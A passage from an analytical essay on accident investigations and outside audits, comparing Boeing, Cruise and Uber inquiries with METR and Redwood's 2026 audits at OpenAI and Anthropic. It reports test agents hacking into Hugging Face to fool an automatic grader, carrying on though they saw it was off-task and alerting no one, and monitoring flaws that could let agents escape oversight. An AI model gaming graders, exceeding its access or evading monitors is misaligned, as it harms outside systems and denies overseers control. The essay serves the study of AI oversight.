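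These changes address the right problem, but they leave the employees on Boeing's payroll. In 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still influence pay and layoffs. Tests that the regulator runs itself can also lack independence in practice. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran those tests as part of recertifying the MAX after the crashes.

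The embedded evaluators that AI companies have promised would work for a different employer, which improves on Boeing's arrangement even if the company still pays the fee. The MAX case suggests giving such evaluators a way to report directly to a regulator, and a duty to do so when they learn of a serious danger. They also need to know about every important change to the system, since an assessment of the 0.6-degree version of MCAS revealed little about the 2.5-degree version. The regulator needs enough experts of its own to understand their reports.

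### Cruise and the missing part of the story

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

An engineering firm that Cruise hired found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after many side impacts, because a stationary car can block traffic or cause another crash, but it is dangerous when somebody is under the car. A better specification would have required the taxi to stay still after hitting a person until someone confirmed it was safe to move. A test that left a dummy under the car could also have revealed the problem, but only if the testers had continued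 the trial after the first impact.

Cruise met regulators the next day. Many of its employees already knew about the dragging, but those at the meetings didn't mention it. Cruise said it had played the full video. Later, a law firm it hired reported that a poor internet connection had interrupted some of the showings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen footage only up to the first stop. It learned about the rest from another government agency, asked for the complete recording and received it on 13 October.

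On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars endangered the public and that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled the software in 950 cars. It later paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator, to which it had submitted crash reports that omitted the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors had cut back the project by then, and in December it stopped funding the robotaxi business.

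In its January 2024 report, the law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence didn't establish that Cruise had intended to deceive them. Cruise's later admission to prosecutors was more damaging. An inquiry commissioned by the company can be useful, and this one made many embarrassing details public, but it can't replace an inquiry by people who can compel answers.

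A rule requiring Cruise to hand over the complete recording within a day or two could have prevented most of the confusion after the dragging, though not the dragging itself, which happened within seconds. A company can choose what to leave out of a written account or a video shown in a meeting. Regulators discovered Cruise's omission because more than one agency had dealt with the company and the agencies compared what they knew.

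### Faults that don't cause accidents

Investigators studied Uber's self-driving division because its car had killed someone. Other developers may also have lacked a safety manager in 2018 without injuring anyone. To measure how much a safety manager reduces risk, researchers would have to compare many companies with and without one, including those that never had a serious crash.

Hindsight also makes the right audit look easier than it would have been. An auditor who visited Uber in January 2018 would have had thousands of design decisions to examine, and wouldn't have known that the rule about discarding past positions mattered more than most of the others. The lack of a safety plan would have been easy to notice, but many companies with good plans still have accidents. An audit could therefore have caught these faults, but nobody can say how likely that was.

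Claims about repairs need similar care. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But the company already knew what had gone wrong when it ran the simulation, so a better test would use crossings the engineers hadn't seen, with different people, lighting and objects.

### Recorders, legal powers and blame

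Good records made all three investigations possible. The Uber car stored its classifications to a tenth of a second, along with video of the road and the operator. The operator told investigators she had been using the car's control tablet before the crash, but the tablet had logged no activity, and the streaming service's records showed that a programme was playing. The Tempe investigation is a good reason to adopt the recorders that Falco and colleagues propose.

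Investigators need more than a recorder if only its owner can interpret the data. In the Tempe investigation, Uber supplied the data and prepared a playback of what the sensors had detected. Investigators checked parts of this account in other ways, for example by watching police drive the same car down the same road at night towards an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle. The driver could see the other officer from 637 feet away. This test was important because the car's video made the road look much darker than it was.

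The NTSB has legal power to demand documents and testimony and to take custody of wreckage. It also lets companies and government agencies take part in the factual work, as Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department did in the Tempe investigation. Their engineers knew things that investigators would have struggled to work out alone, but the board wrote the conclusions itself. This is a sensible way to use a company's expertise without giving it control of the report.

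The NTSB does not decide who is legally at fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages. Companies and employees therefore have less reason to hide mistakes, and investigators are free to look beyond the last person who could have prevented the accident. In Tempe, the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause but addressed its recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal regulator and an association of state vehicle officials. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, so the criminal courts dealt only with the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

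The protection isn't complete, since prosecutors and plaintiffs can still gather their own evidence. An agency that can't punish may learn more, but it depends on other bodies to act on its findings. The board can't force anyone to follow its advice, and more than a year and a half after the crash, it found that Arizona still had no proper approval process for test cars.

Hiring programs have no equivalent of these investigations. An employer could keep a log of every application, score and software version, which would serve as a recorder. The US agency that enforces laws against employment discrimination can demand such records when it investigates a complaint. But the agency is looking for a violation, so the employer has good reason to volunteer as little as possible.

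## Case reports from audits inside AI companies

No agency like the NTSB investigates accidents at AI companies. The outsiders who worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were invited, and they saw what each company agreed to show them. Most of them came from METR, so the public record of such audits largely reflects one organisation's experience.

In a progress report, METR (2025) said it wanted to regularly assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, for the risk that people lose control of its AI systems, and then combine the results into an assessment of the industry. The evidence would come from tests of the most advanced models, the effects of AI in the real world, extrapolation, and information requested from the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR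 access to their most capable internal models, and METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three researchers into its offices to study the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They spent a total of six days there, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

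OpenAI limited the researchers to seven questions agreed beforehand, didn't let them query the main model involved, and could redact anything that wasn't already public, according to Goyal and colleagues. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, although the agents had been breaking into systems for about two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own report discusses the whole period, but in less depth.

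The investigation changed the explanation for the break-in. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the test problems were impossible, so the agents looked for ways to make the automatic marking system accept false solutions, and the attack on Hugging Face became part of that effort. Storing the answers more securely may not be enough to prevent a repeat, because agents trying to fool the marking system could benefit from attacking anything that might reveal how it works.

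The agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment. Most carried on anyway, and one explained that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Only a handful of roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting anyone at OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). An auditor who had only asked the models whether such an attack was allowed might well have received the right answer without learning what they would do.

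The researchers at OpenAI couldn't run experiments on the main model, such as giving it a solvable problem or removing the other agents it could copy. In the Tempe investigation, by contrast, police were able to drive the Uber car down the same road again. METR had argued soon after the break-in that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and study their training data, so that they could look for the cause in the training and find out whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

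Redaction was a smaller problem. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But that statement alone gives too favourable an impression, because the agreed questions and the six-day limit had already excluded a lot.

### An AI model reads the evidence

The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. Three people each reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need about 49 days to finish. The researchers therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

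GPT-5.6 Sol was an unreliable investigator. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous", and the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The model could also have lied. The researchers noticed no lies, but weren't confident they would have detected them. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks future investigators probably will.

These doubts affect some findings more than others. Anyone with access to the log can check the messages the report quotes. The finding that no agent alerted a human is also fairly safe, since OpenAI's staff would probably have noticed an alert. The number of agents that considered alerting a human is less certain, because the model may have missed some.

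Reading a sample by hand is a limited check. If the researchers had read 300 random messages from those the model had set aside and found none important, the rule of three would still allow for up to 700 important ones among the rest.

Investigators could measure the problem by adding invented messages to a copy of the log and counting how many the model finds, as in the experiments with planted flaws. They could also repeat the analysis with a model from a different developer. OpenAI is unlikely to send its records to a competitor, but it could run a model with public weights on its own machines.

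### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better versions of themselves.) In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold.

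In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion on the subject. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially at an earlier stage than the company had considered. METR had some non-public evidence for its reviews, including results from internal monitoring and five passages missing from the public version, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But it was mostly judging an argument that Anthropic had written.

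From 12 August to 29 October, METR itself examined the company's data on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The main measurement uses an index, adapted from one by the research institute Epoch AI, that combines scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. Since then it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 23 months.

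METR's overall judgement is less precise. It thinks the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The wider range makes sense because a statistical interval doesn't cover every source of error. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

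Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Suppose half the time on a project goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for training runs that take as long as before. The whole project then goes only

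1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

times as fast. So even if the employees were right about their own work, METR's estimate could be right too.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

METR also tried to find out why progress had sped up. It is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the reason. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the change but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it considers that figure very uncertain. On the simplest reading, this means that if Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate, it would improve them at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

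In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who had investigated OpenAI, thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold already. This is uncertain from the published numbers, because the index estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of two and its interval extends well to either side. It also depends on what the threshold covers. If it covers all of the acceleration, METR's best guess of about two puts Anthropic at the threshold. If it covers only AI's contribution, which is 80% of the extra speed, the factor is about 1.8 and Anthropic is still below it.

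This threshold is also vaguely specified, and more is at stake than with a hiring gap because it determines when the company's strongest safeguards are required. A better version would name the index, the comparison period and how likely it must be that the threshold has been crossed before the safeguards are required. For example, if Anthropic had to act once there was a 20% chance, it couldn't wait for conclusive evidence.

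### What the deeper access changed

METR's check of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September was much more limited. METR had ten business days of access to the model through its programming interface, and the company edited the text. Comparing the two pieces of work can't show exactly how much the deeper access helped, because they addressed different questions and the later one covered newer models.

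Access to unreleased models helped. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump, with the Mythos model, and no lasting change in speed. thezvi, who was sceptical of that argument, points out that it is inconsistent with the internal models. Three of them finished training between July and October, so an outsider who tested only the products on sale would have missed the best evidence.

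The new data barely changed the estimated acceleration. The system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes the unreleased models, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

The access also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what was happening inside the company. METR read the public and private versions of the August risk report, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its earlier review of the February report, METR had found the evidence too weak to support the report's conclusion.

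The evidence seems to have changed minds at METR as well. According to thezvi, the team there hadn't expected substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that the researchers simply found what they were looking for, though it doesn't prove the new estimate is right.

### Evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and tell readers that they rested on redacted material. It also included a table showing which important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But readers can't check the 80% figure, or METR's view that nothing it saw would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in that view because its understanding of the possible obstacles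 changed several times during the assessment. It accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

In the four-company report from the spring and the August investigation at OpenAI, METR could state that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important. The contrast is partly because an explanation of why research has sped up might help a competitor build a better model, while an account of how agents misbehaved wouldn't help much.

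In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he says that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration in AI development would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He thinks the company made the right choice but is still weighing it, and he promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

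This defence has some merit. Anthropic let METR publish the main finding even though it was awkward for a company whose chief executive had called in September for slower progress, so the redactions weren't simply a way to hide bad news. But McCandlish gives both commercial and safety reasons, and a reader can't tell which led Anthropic to remove a particular passage. If the reason was commercial, the public has lost evidence so that Anthropic could keep an advantage.

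Anthropic could give a second team the same access and ask it to estimate the acceleration separately. If the two teams agreed, readers would have more reason to trust them without seeing the evidence. The second team could also judge each redaction and publish how many it thought were necessary for safety. Anthropic would have to trust a few more people with its secrets, but that is a much smaller risk than publishing them.

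### The terms for embedded evaluators

On 15 October Anthropic announced broader terms for outside evaluators, which McCandlish describes as separate from the assessment of research speed. The terms divide evaluators into three tiers, according to CNA and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
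| 2 | None named | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| 3 | METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

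These rules are better than the ones for the assessment of research speed, because a company has a reason to redact less if it knows an evaluator may publicly call a redaction unjustified. How much better depends on what the categories include. Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as examples of what may be too commercially sensitive to publish. If the categories include such information, Anthropic could remove much the same kind of evidence as it did in November.

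Even METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. There are good reasons to protect each of these, but withholding them limits what an evaluator can check. Without customers' conversations, an evaluator can't directly examine whether a chatbot encourages emotional dependence, one of the harms Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover. If lawyers run the inquiry into an incident, the company may be able to keep the most useful account of it confidential. A new architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, and an evaluator assessing how well the company can monitor the model would need to know that.

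Anthropic says that anyone who evaluates frontier models needs expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Its first tier does not meet the last condition, because SecureBio needs approval to publish its review of the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also at an early stage, and it is hard to see how it meets the independence condition given Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic.

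METR comes much closer to independence because it runs on donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors that regulators keep at the largest banks. Unlike those banks, however, Anthropic chose its inspector.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI had earlier tried a similar arrangement on stricter terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study how the company monitors its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The company accompanied them on site and lent them computers that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

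METR and Redwood found several weaknesses that could have let agents escape monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the safeguards it uses in practice, but neither group has verified this. A short return visit to test the fixes would have made the result much more useful.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the pilot ended. A delay is reasonable when a report describes security flaws, since publishing them before they are fixed would help attackers. But the summary described the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI had been expanding the system even during the pilot. When the summary came out, readers couldn't tell how many of its findings still applied.

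OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose independently what it had removed. This is worse than the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic, because readers of that report knew that most of the best evidence was missing and could lower their confidence in the conclusions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

The companies are worried about trade secrets as well as embarrassment. Evaluators who work inside one company may later work with or for its competitors, and could take its secrets with them. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic had recently become more open in its talks, according to CNA. Bans on moving directly to a competitor and penalties for leaks would address part of the worry about trade secrets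 without giving the company control over the report.

The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, publish assessments promptly, and tell readers about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews may be the most valuable of these, because an engineer at an AI company may be as reluctant to criticise a launch decision in front of a manager as some Boeing employees were to report concerns about the 737 MAX.
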